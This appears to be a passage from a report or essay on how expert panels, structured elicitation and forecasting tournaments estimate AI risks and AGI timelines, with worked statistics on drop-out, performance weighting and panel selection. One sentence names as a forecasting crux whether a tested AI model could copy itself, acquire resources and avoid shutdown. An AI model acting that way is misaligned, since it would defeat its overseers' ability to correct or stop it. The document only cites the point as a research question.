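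One question avoided the problem by asking all the panellists which of the 24 risks concerned them most, with up to three choices each. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by centralisation of power with 23.5%. Both also ranked high in the specialists' severity ratings, which suggests that those specialists' worries weren't unusual. Overreliance on AI came eighth among the whole panel's concerns but only 20th in the specialists' severity ratings, so letting people choose their own areas doesn't always push a risk up the list. Organisers of future studies could also ask a random sample of the other panellists to rate each risk, and report their answers separately from the specialists'.

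### What counted as a catastrophe

An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or less measurable "civilizational-scale" harm, such as a global collapse of democracy. This threshold is much lower than the near-extinction readers may picture. The first two criteria are equivalent only if one death is treated as equal to a $100,000 loss.

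One panellist thought governments and companies would struggle to keep the cost of AI discrimination under $20 billion a year. Over five years that comes to $100 billion, so a harm that few people would call a catastrophe could reach the top of the scale. The team had first set the financial threshold for that level at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some risks were already causing more damage than that each year. The next level down still ended at $10 billion, so a panellist expecting a $50 billion loss had no correct level to choose.

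The low threshold of one million deaths also makes the results hard to compare with those of forecasting tournaments, whose estimates for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%. Karger and colleagues, for example, set the threshold at 800 million. The difference in definitions could account for much of the gap between the panel's estimates and the forecasters', though the panel might also have been far more pessimistic.

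Readers also can't combine the risks into one overall probability, because the risks aren't independent and some overlap. An AI-designed bioweapon, for example, could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%, but that calculation doesn't apply here. The team didn't ask about the combined chance and warns against drawing conclusions about it.

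It also warns that its experts have no track record of accurate forecasting and that the percentages summarise their beliefs. Small changes to the definitions could move individual risks across the 10% line. The figure "18 of 24" is therefore less solid than the broader finding that these specialists take many kinds of large-scale harm seriously.

### Where the panel reached consensus

The team applied a formal test of consensus only to two other sets of questions, about who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. On these five-point scales, at least 90% of the answers had to be within one point of the median. According to the methods section, more than 60% also had to be exactly at the median, but this threshold is more than 50% in a supplement, and the captions give only the 90% condition. Organisers should state one rule before the first round, because the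 number of "consensus" findings can depend on it.

Experts agreed more about extreme ratings than about moderate ones. Where the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of the results met the test, compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". The test itself probably accounts for part of this difference. A median of 5 on a five-point scale requires at least half the answers to be 5, which almost meets the test's second condition, while a median of 3 guarantees no such agreement.

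The findings on responsibility are still informative. For nearly all the risks, the median panellist rated the developers of general-purpose AI, as well as governments and other regulators, "highly" or "primarily" responsible. These ratings are partly judgements about who ought to act, so even complete agreement couldn't make them accurate in the way a forecast can be.

### How drop-out can look like persuasion

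Of the 272 panellists, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. That is a high rate for a Delphi study, but even a fairly small loss of panellists can make agreement appear to grow.

Suppose 70 of 100 panellists initially favour a claim and 30 oppose it. Before the second round, 10% of the majority and 40% of the minority drop out, perhaps because the feedback made the minority feel they were wasting their time. Nobody who stays changes their mind.

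| | In favour | Against | Total | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 70 | 30 | 100 | 70% |
| Round 2 | 63 | 18 | 81 | 78% |
| Round 3, with the same drop-out rates | 57 | 11 | 68 | 84% |

Each round of losses multiplies the odds in favour by 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5, just as the response ratio k does in a survey. A study that defined consensus as 80% would report it after the third round.

Some evidence suggests that dissenters drop out of Delphi studies. Sackman found only one study of Delphi drop-outs, Michael Bedford's 1972 study of communication services in the home. The people who left had answered fewer questions and been considerably more critical of the study than those who stayed. People who criticise a questionnaire don't always hold a minority view on its subject, but a sceptic about AI risk could easily do both.

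Organisers can separate drop-out from persuasion by comparing the final answers with the same people's first answers. In the example, the 81 people who took part in round 2 were already 78% in favour in round 1, so the feedback had persuaded nobody. If those 81 had ended at 85%, drop-out would account for eight points of the rise and persuasion for seven. Organisers should also publish a result that includes the last answer of everyone who left. In the original example, that result would stay at 70%.

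In the first step of the example, 19% of the panel drops out, slightly less than the 21% who dropped out of the 2026 study. Drop-out isn't in that study's list of limitations. If 90% of those who finished the study agreed on a rating, and the drop-out rate was the same for every question, the share of the original panel who agreed could be anywhere from 71% to 92%. The true figure is probably nearer 92%, since many people must have left because they were busy.

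Stable answers can be misleading too. To save panellists time, the team pre-filled later rounds with their earlier answers. This probably helped keep people in the study, but it made panellists who reconsidered and kept their answers look the same as those who clicked through without reading. Sackman suspected, conversely, that holdouts in older studies may have given in just to spare everyone another round.

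### Sackman's attack and later comparisons

Early experiments at RAND used factual questions that an almanac could answer, so the researchers could check the results. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, found that the procedure made groups' estimates more accurate. How people changed their answers depended on how far those answers were from the group's median and from the truth. The effect of distance from the truth is encouraging, because the panellists could see only the median, so some of them must have had a sense of how good their first answers were.

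After examining about 150 Delphi studies, Sackman recommended that governments and companies stop using the method until experiments had shown that it worked. He complained that organisers often picked panellists they knew, and described a study of safe limits for asbestos exposure in which all but one of the health experts had financial ties to the asbestos industry. Anonymity would have made such a panel more persuasive to outsiders but no less biased.

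Sackman also argued that Delphi produces "specious consensus", because panellists who see the median learn which answer is supposed to be right. He compared this effect to the psychologist Muzafer Sherif's experiments in the 1930s. In a dark room, a stationary point of light seems to move. People who judged the movement alone gave quite different answers, but after a few rounds of hearing one another's estimates they settled on a common figure.

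The comparison fits the long-run future of AI better than almanac questions. Panellists estimating a city's population may remember something relevant, but those estimating the chance of a catastrophe have much less to check the group's answer against. Sackman didn't systematically compare Delphi with other methods, though, so he couldn't show that an ordinary committee would have done better. Helmer replied that Sackman's attack rested almost entirely on misconceptions.

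By one estimate, researchers had carried out about 1,500 Delphi studies by 1979, but evaluation of the method lagged far behind. In 1991 Fred Woudenberg reviewed the research, found no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other ways of combining judgements, and concluded that its consensus came mainly from pressure to conform. In *Zur Evaluation der Delphi-Technik* (1996), Häder still described the evaluation of the method's quality as incomplete.

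Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, reached a more favourable conclusion by counting experimental comparisons:

| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining the answers of people who don't interact | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary discussion groups | 5 | 1 | 2 |

If Delphi made no difference and the studies were independent, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur about 1% of the time. The figure for 5 to 1 is about 22%, so the advantage over ordinary discussion is much less certain. The counts don't measure how large the improvements were, and researchers may have left disappointing results unpublished. Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage over other structured methods, and noted that laboratory versions often differed from the original idea in the panellists' expertise and the type of feedback.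 *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* adds that validation studies are few and often leave out the relevant conditions.

The evidence gives organisers a reason to prefer Delphi to a single round of answers when panellists have useful knowledge about the question, but it gives much less support for using Delphi to predict unprecedented events.

### Moving toward the truth or the majority

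Delphi improves a group's accuracy only if people who start out wrong move toward the truth more than people who start out right move away from it. Showing participants each other's reasons may help with this, even if it doesn't increase consensus. According to Sackman, Dalkey found that showing people the median alone produced as much consensus as showing them reasons too. But *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (2014) cites a 1974 experiment by Roger Best in which a Delphi group that saw both statistics and reasons was more accurate than one that saw only statistics.

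Goldman's account of independence points the same way, because panellists can look for flaws in an argument but not in a median.

Bolger and colleagues tested how people respond when a majority disagrees with them and gives reasons. They asked 252 people recruited online to make ten short-term yes-or-no forecasts. Each person then saw a set of 6 to 18 answers with reasons, and two-thirds of the answers always contradicted the person's own. Few people gave way, and at most little more than one answer in ten changed. Changes for the better roughly balanced changes for the worse, so the feedback didn't make the forecasts more accurate overall.

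That result is less discouraging than it sounds, because participants started with more right answers than wrong ones. Most first answers were right on eight of the ten questions, and opinion was evenly split on the other two. If 70% of the first answers were right and equal numbers of changes went each way, people who were wrong must have switched at 2.3 times the rate of people who were right. Participants could apparently tell, to some extent, when the opposing majority was correct. In a real panel, only people in the minority would face an opposing majority, so the same ability would help whenever the majority was right. However, the participants weren't experts, and an expert with a public position might be even more reluctant to change an answer.

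*Improving the Delphi process* (Bolger and Wright, 2011) recommends asking panellists for detailed reasoning and using that as the feedback. Organisers could show the reasons before the numbers, so that panellists judge each argument without knowing how popular it is. Organisers should also include the minority's best arguments, even if only one person made them.

With a large panel, the organisers could also test how feedback affects the answers. After the first round, they would randomly divide the panel into three groups. One would see the median, another the median and the reasons, and the third nothing, and everyone would then answer again. The third group is needed because people may improve just by thinking about a question twice. If the first two groups changed their answers by similar amounts, the reasons probably had little influence. The organisers would also need some questions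 that events will settle within a few months, to find out which group had moved closer to the truth.

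## Weighting experts by tested performance

Organisers of a Delphi study usually give every panellist an equal say, including those who are very overconfident. Structured elicitation protocols, which are formal methods for getting probabilities from experts and combining them, offer other ways to decide whose opinion should count. The classical model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) normally gives everyone in a varied group equal weight after a discussion. The Sheffield framework requires the group to agree on one answer.

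### Cooke's classical model

The test consists of seed questions, usually 10 to 15 of them, from the experts' own field. The organisers know the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. The procedure goes like this:

1. For every seed question and every real question, each expert gives a 5%, a 50% and a 95% quantile. The truth should have a 5% chance of being below the first number, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third.
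2. The organisers count how many true answers to the seed questions fell into each of the four bins that these numbers create.
3. They give each expert a calibration score and an information score, and multiply the two to get a weight.
4. They use the weights to combine the experts' answers to the real questions.

If an expert's probabilities are right, the four bins should contain about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the truths. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the statistic that compares these expected shares (pₖ) with the actual ones (sₖ) over N seed questions:

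T = 2N × Σ sₖ × ln(sₖ / pₖ)

The sum is the relative entropy, which is zero when the two sets of shares match and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance, calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose there are ten seed questions, and the truths for expert A fall 1, 4, 4, 1 across the bins. Then T = 20 × [0.2 × ln(0.1 / 0.05) + 0.8 × ln(0.4 / 0.45)], or 0.89, and the score is 0.83. For expert B they fall 3, 2, 2, 3, so T is 15.0 and the score is about 0.002. The score drops steeply between these two cases:

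| Truths in the four bins | Truths outside the 90% interval | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2 | 0.83 |
| 2, 3, 4, 1 | 3 | 0.31 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 6 | 0.002 |

An expert could score well just by giving enormously wide intervals, which is why the model also scores information. For each question, the organisers take the smallest range that contains every expert's numbers and the truth, and extend it by 10% at each end. If rₖ is the fraction of that range taken up by bin k, then:

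information = Σ pₖ × ln(pₖ / rₖ), averaged over the seed questions

Suppose that on a question with a range of 0 to 100, A's quantiles are 20, 40 and 70 and B's are 35, 40 and 45. A's information is then 0.39 and B's is 1.76. If these values were typical, A's weight would be 0.83 × 0.39, or 0.32, and B's would be 0.002 × 1.76, or about 0.003. A would have 99% of their combined weight despite B's narrower intervals.

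Most versions of the model also give no weight to experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off. The organisers try different cut-offs, score each resulting combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keep the cut-off that does best, which would probably exclude B.

### IDEA and the Sheffield framework

IDEA needs no seed questions. Its organisers recruit a varied group of experts and usually ask each one for four things about each quantity: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the first two. The organisers rescale the intervals to the same confidence level so that people can compare them. The experts then see the group's answers and discuss them to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, without having to agree. Afterwards, each expert privately gives a second set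 of answers, which the organisers average across the group.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested this with questions about future events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as starfish numbers and water temperature. They invited 305 people, of whom 76 completed the first round and 58 the second, and randomly assigned participants to eight groups. When the answers to 13 questions became known, six of the eight group averages were more accurate than three-quarters of the individuals. In the typical group, the average 80% interval contained the truth 69% of the time before discussion and 77% afterwards.

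The study had no control group, so people may have improved just by looking at the questions again. Pooling all 58 people did no better than a typical group of five to nine, as the formula for correlated opinions would predict if their errors were strongly correlated.

The Sheffield framework also starts with private judgements. A facilitator turns them into probability distributions, shows them to the group and leads a discussion. The group then agrees on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after hearing everything. The discussion lets people weigh arguments by their quality, which they can't do if their judgements are simply averaged. But it brings back the pressure to conform that Delphi's inventors wanted to remove, and the result depends heavily on how well the facilitator restrains dominant members. Readers need the private distributions as well as the final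 one, since the final one would look the same whether the group had agreed from the start or one person had pressured the others into agreeing.

### Do performance weights beat a simple average?

Researchers have had to test the model on its seed questions. The obvious test would be to compare weighted and unweighted answers with the truth on the real questions, but organisers turn to experts mostly when data are unavailable, so they rarely learn the truth in time.

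*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) analysed 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of them when the same seed questions were used to set the weights and test the result. This comparison unduly favours performance weights because they were fitted to the questions used to test them. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes the same objection to Cooke's earlier comparisons, and adds that those comparisons measured success by the model's own combined score.

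Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested the method on questions that hadn't been used to set the weights. Clemen left out one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others, and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favorable would happen about 21% of the time. Lin and Cheng applied the same approach to 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights, but it was no longer significant when they expanded the analysis to 40.

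Cooke replied that leaving out one question is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, another says 20%, and it lands heads five times in ten. The two experts predicted the tosses equally well, so they get equal weight and their combined forecast is 50%. Removing one tail gives the first expert four times the second's weight, which lowers the forecast for the missing tail to 32%. Removing a head lowers the forecast for that head by the same amount, so every prediction is worse than the 50% forecast from the full data.

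To reduce this problem, Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the seed questions, tested them on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights outscored equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. Their combined score was typically 1.44 times that of equal weights, down from 3.36 times when the same questions were used to set and test the weights. The ratio was 7.5 in one study and less than 0.5 in another.

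The combined score also doesn't show that, on the held-out questions, the performance-weighted answers were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but somewhat less well calibrated. A factory manager choosing a maintenance schedule might accept that trade-off, but someone estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe should be more reluctant, because a narrower distribution leaves out the unlikely outcomes where the danger lies.

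An earlier analysis of 62 studies provides some evidence that doesn't rely on the model's own score. The performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one in 74% of 75 million predictions. The predictions come from reshuffling the same few hundred or thousand seed questions, so they are much weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be, but the direction of the result is encouraging.

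Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, applied Cooke's weights to the Great Barrier Reef data. Only 23 of the 58 people had calibration scores above 0.05. The best version of the weights raised the typical group's combined score from 0.41 to 0.60, entirely by making the answers more informative. The researchers set and tested the weights on the same questions, so even this modest gain may be an overestimate.

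The method of averaging forecasts mattered more. Averaging people's quantiles, the usual practice with IDEA, gave a combined score of only 0.14, compared with 0.41 for averaging their probabilities with equal weights. Suppose one expert puts the arrival of some AI capability between 2028 and 2032, and another puts it between 2060 and 2100. Averaging the quantiles gives 2044 to 2066, mostly years that both consider unlikely. Averaging the probabilities keeps both possibilities. Organisers can get this improvement without writing seed questions.

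### What weighting does to selection

Performance weights can reduce the influence of a confident volunteer. If nine panellists put the chance of some event at 5% and a tenth puts it at 60%, the simple average is 10.5%. If the tenth does badly enough on the seed questions to get only 1% of the weight, the average falls to about 5.6%. Peer ratings and years of experience don't reliably identify such people. In the reef study, the most accurate and best-calibrated participants were people no colleague had recommended.

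Weighting can't restore a view that nobody on the panel holds, because a weighted average lies between the lowest and highest answers. If every participant gives a probability between 10% and 40%, and the people who refused to take part would have said 1%, no set of weights can bring the result below 10%. The seed questions won't reveal the problem, because the panel could still be very well calibrated on them.

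The cut-off can also exclude most of a panel. In 12 of the 33 studies in Colson and Cooke's table, the most commonly used version of the weights has exactly the same scores as the best expert, which implies that everyone else got no weight. Those studies include panels of 18, 20 and 21 people. The remaining expert may well be the best guide to the truth, but it would be misleading to report one person's view as the panel's consensus.

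Testing might also affect who joins a panel. Eminent people have more to lose from a poor score, and may prefer a panel that takes their expertise for granted. They would have some reason to worry, since Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate. Experts are less likely to refuse if organisers promise to publish scores without names.

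Clemen also questioned whether experts have an incentive to answer honestly. In the ten-question example, an expert whose intervals contained all ten true values would score 0.55, while one who missed two would score 0.83. An expert who was sure of all ten answers could therefore score higher by getting two wrong on purpose. Cooke's defence is that honesty gives the best expected score in the long run, but ten questions are too few for that to apply.

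### Seed questions for long-run AI forecasts

An organiser who wants to weight opinions about AI in 2050 has to test people on questions that will be resolved much sooner, such as next year's benchmark scores or company spending. The argument for this is that the test measures how well people judge their own uncertainty, as well as what they know. Someone whose 90% intervals miss the true answer six times in ten on next year's questions is unlikely to give trustworthy intervals for 2050.

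The case against weighting experts this way is that short-run seed questions and long-run questions may require different skills. People can often answer the short-run ones by extending a trend, whereas disagreements about the long run are largely about whether trends will break. An engineer who follows every model release might do very well on the seed questions without any special insight into how governments would respond to machines that can do every job. Hemming and colleagues write that it would be useful to know when seed questions become too distant from the real ones to predict performance. The cross-validation studies can't show this, because they only tested whether performance on some seed questions predicted performance on others from the same study.

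Seed questions are better at identifying people whose intervals are far too narrow than at ranking everyone else. Organisers could check how far ahead the skill extends by setting weights with questions that resolve in six months and testing them on questions that resolve in three years. If the advantage over equal weights had mostly disappeared by then, there would be little reason to use the weights for forecasts about 2050.

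Many of the obvious seed questions for AI forecasts also depend on the same thing, the pace of AI progress. Suppose all ten are about benchmark scores at the end of the year, and progress turns out to be faster than almost anyone expected. The true values will then fall in the upper bins of nearly every expert's forecasts. A careful expert will look badly calibrated because of one surprise, while an enthusiast who always predicts rapid progress will get most of the weight. If progress were unusually slow, sceptics would get most of the weight instead.

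The formula for T assumes that seed questions are independent. In simulations where they weren't, Calleo found that a test meant to reject 5% of perfectly calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them. Three real studies with 18 to 21 seed questions had the equivalent of only about 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, adding more questions can't provide the equivalent of more than about 15 independent ones.

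A rough correction is to replace N in the formula with the effective number of questions. If the ten questions in the earlier example counted as only five, B's score would rise from 0.002 to 0.06, and A's from 0.83 to 0.93. A's score would then be about 16 times B's instead of about 460 times. Organisers can also choose seeds with less in common, for instance by mixing benchmark scores with electricity use, court rulings and hospital purchases. But each choice affects whose knowledge gets rewarded, so organisers should fix the questions before they know who will be on the panel.

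The model also requires quantities that can take a range of values, such as the date when high-level machine intelligence arrives, although an answer of "never" doesn't fit. It can't be used for the question of whether AI will cause human extinction, because a yes-or-no event has no 5% or 95% quantile.

### Turning benchmark results into risk estimates

SaferAI, a nonprofit, has used structured elicitation to study a question closer to the present, how much AI helps cybercriminals. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts to estimate the chance that a criminal group already inside a large company's systems could create working malware. They told the experts the chance was 25% without AI. The experts then looked at five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and for each one estimated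 the chance if that task were the hardest the criminals' AI could solve.

The two-hour workshop followed the IDEA protocol. For each task, people had seven and a half minutes to read and answer, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise. Of the 20 people invited, 11 accepted, but two couldn't attend and two left after an hour. SaferAI then excluded two who had misunderstood the question, which left five people with usable answers to every task.

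On average, they thought that the AI models of early 2025 raised the chance from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The averages conceal a split between the two discussion groups. These are the estimates for the fourth task, which had taken the fastest human team about four hours:

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
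|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% |
| Group B | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% |

The overall average after discussion is 48%, which is at least seven points away from everyone's answer. Group A thought technical help would matter a great deal to criminals with limited skills. Group B thought real attacks are much messier than isolated puzzles. The groups already differed before they discussed this task, but by then they had discussed three others. Because the members of each group agreed so closely, the five answers may amount to little more than two opinions. Organisers could check this by swapping some members between groups halfway through.

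The discussion helped in one case. On the first and easiest task, one person answered 75% when everyone else answered between 25% and 35%, then changed to 30%. The 75% answer looks like a misunderstanding, and a single-round survey would have counted it.

Murray's team took a simple mean of the answers instead of weighting them by performance. With so few people, weighting would probably have let one group's answers determine the result. Seed questions could still have shown whether either group was overconfident, although a two-hour workshop left hardly any time for them. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) points out that more seed questions improve estimates of each expert's skill but take more of the experts' time.

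The larger project that followed used nine experts for a single attack scenario, who gave estimates in two rounds with a discussion in between. The experts worked in their own time over a longer period because a model can have dozens of values to estimate at five levels of AI ability (*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, 2025). In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) report that answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. The spread also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the experts disagreed most about the most capable systems, which policymakers most want to know about. The team advises against using its exact figures for decisions.

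The team used language models as simulated experts for the other eight scenarios. Where the team could compare them with humans, the models gave similar probabilities but lower estimates of total risk and narrower uncertainty ranges. Simulated panels avoid refusals and drop-outs, and organisers can easily give them hundreds of seed questions. But several personas run on one model share its training data and mistakes, so their narrow range is poor evidence that the answer is known precisely.

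Human experts also struggle to give informed judgements without earlier data, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on an expert workshop. The report adds that attacks carried out without AI are becoming hard to identify, so even a baseline like the 25% will be difficult to establish, and that researchers may have to run trials comparing people working with and without AI. Such trials could also supply seed questions. Experts would predict each result before publication, and their scores would help determine how much weight to give their estimates of attacks that nobody can safely test.

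## Using forecasting panels and prediction markets

Cooke's method tests experts on a dozen or so questions before weighting their opinions. Superforecasters have already passed a much longer test. According to Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), the organisers of the original tournaments ranked participants after seasons of about nine months and more than 100 questions. They mostly used the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no event is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower scores are better. Traders in prediction markets take no test beforehand, but those who keep getting things wrong lose money and, with it, influence on the price.

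Forecasting panels and prediction markets both favour people who are accurate about the next few months. These people may or may not know more than others about the next few decades.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It contacted people at universities, companies and think tanks, and asked its professional contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and analysts used the applicants' publications and work histories to decide who was an expert and in what field. The final group had 169 forecasters, roughly half of them superforecasters. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, told Rodriguez and Harris that the group was "in many ways a convenience sample" of people willing to spend four months on the project.

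Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that about 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter suggested that joining was a much stranger decision for an expert than for someone who already enjoyed forecasting tournaments, so the experts who joined may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas. Nobody tested this explanation, but a tournament could plausibly attract worried experts and put off the rest in this way.

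Participants first forecast alone. They then worked in teams of their own kind, then in mixed teams, and finally looked at what other teams had written. Hadshar gives the median final forecasts for AI, counting a fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction:

| Outcome | Superforecasters (88) | AI experts (about 30) |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
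| AI causes extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive explain only a little of the gap. The experts' median date was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060. In a survey after the tournament, when asked to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% and the experts put it at 6%. Without that assumption, the same people had given about 0.2% and 2%, so the assumption narrowed the gap from ninefold to sixfold.

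The organisers offered prizes for persuasive reasoning, but Karger and colleagues report that neither side materially changed the other's views. Some participants blamed the format, in which they exchanged written comments with mostly anonymous teammates. One recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply and having forgotten the subject by then.

### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

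*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a study in which the institute gave participants a better chance to persuade each other. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, they read, made forecasts and talked, including on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

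The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention AI risk had started getting from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4, not to anything the sceptics had told them.

The study's medians can't be used to estimate what experts think. The organisers chose people because they disagreed, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, referred some of the worried participants. But the study is good evidence about why people disagree. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well by the end, so ignorance of the arguments can't be the main reason these sceptics weren't worried.

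Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Based on how a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant expected to change their forecasts, the organisers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap of 22.7 percentage points between them by about 1.2 points on average.

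The two groups' forecasts for the distant future were much closer. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% to a wider range of terrible outcomes within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. A poll that asked only about this century would make them seem to disagree about whether AI is dangerous at all.

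Another strong crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg's team thinks this is most likely because people would see a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign of new evidence. That is reasonable for each person, but it means the 11 opinions in each group would tend to shift together.

### Who joined LEAP

Through LEAP, the institute has asked the same people new questions every month or so since June 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say they wanted the prominent experts policymakers would be most inclined to consult. They drew up lists of highly cited computer scientists, researchers with top-rated conference papers, leading economists, people who had worked on major AI models or at well-funded AI companies, and policy institute staff.

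| Group | People on the list | Completed at least one survey | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

People on these lists recommended another 172 candidates, and most of the other 59 members of the 339-person expert panel presumably came from this group. Superforecasters were far more willing to take part, and about 60 of the 67 invited did.

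Murphy's team compared the first survey's respondents with its target group, so we can calculate some response ratios. People with ties to effective altruism, which the team defined broadly to include anyone who works on AI safety, made up 14% of the target group and 28% of respondents. They were therefore about 2.4 times as likely to take part as everyone else. Staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of the target group but only 8% of respondents, so they were about 0.4 times as likely to take part as everyone else.

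These ratios are for affiliations, and the effect on opinions is smaller. If 80% of people with ties to effective altruism hold some view and 40% of everyone else does, the true share in the target group is 46% and the share among respondents is 51%. A k of about 1.25 for the opinion itself would produce the same difference.

Weighting the answers to correct for both imbalances barely changed the results. This is reassuring, but weighting can't help if the lab employees who joined think differently from the colleagues who ignored the email.

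In LEAP's first three waves, the four kinds of expert gave similar forecasts. Of 408 comparisons between them, 32 were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20. Experts disagreed within each profession rather than between professions. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from differences between people, and the other half from each person's own uncertainty. Müller and Bostrom also found that which list of experts they surveyed made little difference to forecast dates, but a large difference to estimates of harm, which LEAP hardly covered in those waves.

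Economic questions are a harder test of whether professions differ, since economists have specialist knowledge of them. In a separate study, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) and several universities collected forecasts of AI's economic effects from 401 ordinary Americans, 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, and 38 forecasters with strong track records. The survey ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026. New models could have changed people's minds during that period, so anyone comparing the groups should check that they answered at about the same time.

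### The 2050 and 2047 medians

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked when AGI would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median year of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. A newspaper could easily misreport this as "experts expect AGI by 2050".

Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's members would agree that AGI exists. The median was 80% in both groups. Panellists then estimated when this would happen, assuming that it does. On that assumption, experts put the probability at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

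We multiply by 0.8 to get the overall chance of AGI by a given year. That chance is about 40% by 2050 and reaches 50% only around 2057, when the chance under the assumed timeline reaches 62.5%. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from two questions, but the seven-year difference is larger than the gap between the experts and the superforecasters.

LEAP and ESPAI also defined their milestones differently. LEAP's panellists were forecasting AGI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote in the same article gives a stricter standard, beating the best humans at most non-physical tasks. ESPAI's HLMI includes physical work as well, yet ESPAI's 2023 forecast for it was 2047. LEAP's panellists thus expected an apparently easier milestone to arrive later, even after more than two years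 of rapid progress.

A panel is better at measuring changes in opinion than at predicting when something will happen. In 2025 and again in 2026, LEAP asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These increases can't come from a change in who took part. On an open forecasting website, the crowd's forecast can change just because different people are taking part.

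### Scoring people against one another

Money is a poor incentive for forecasts about 2100 because few of the forecasters will be alive when the questions resolve. The 2022 tournament set aside money for bonuses on questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030. For later dates it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own forecasts and then predicted those of the superforecasters and the experts. The organisers rewarded accurate predictions of those groups' forecasts. The published medians of 0.38% and 3% come from the participants' own forecasts, which were not paid for accuracy.

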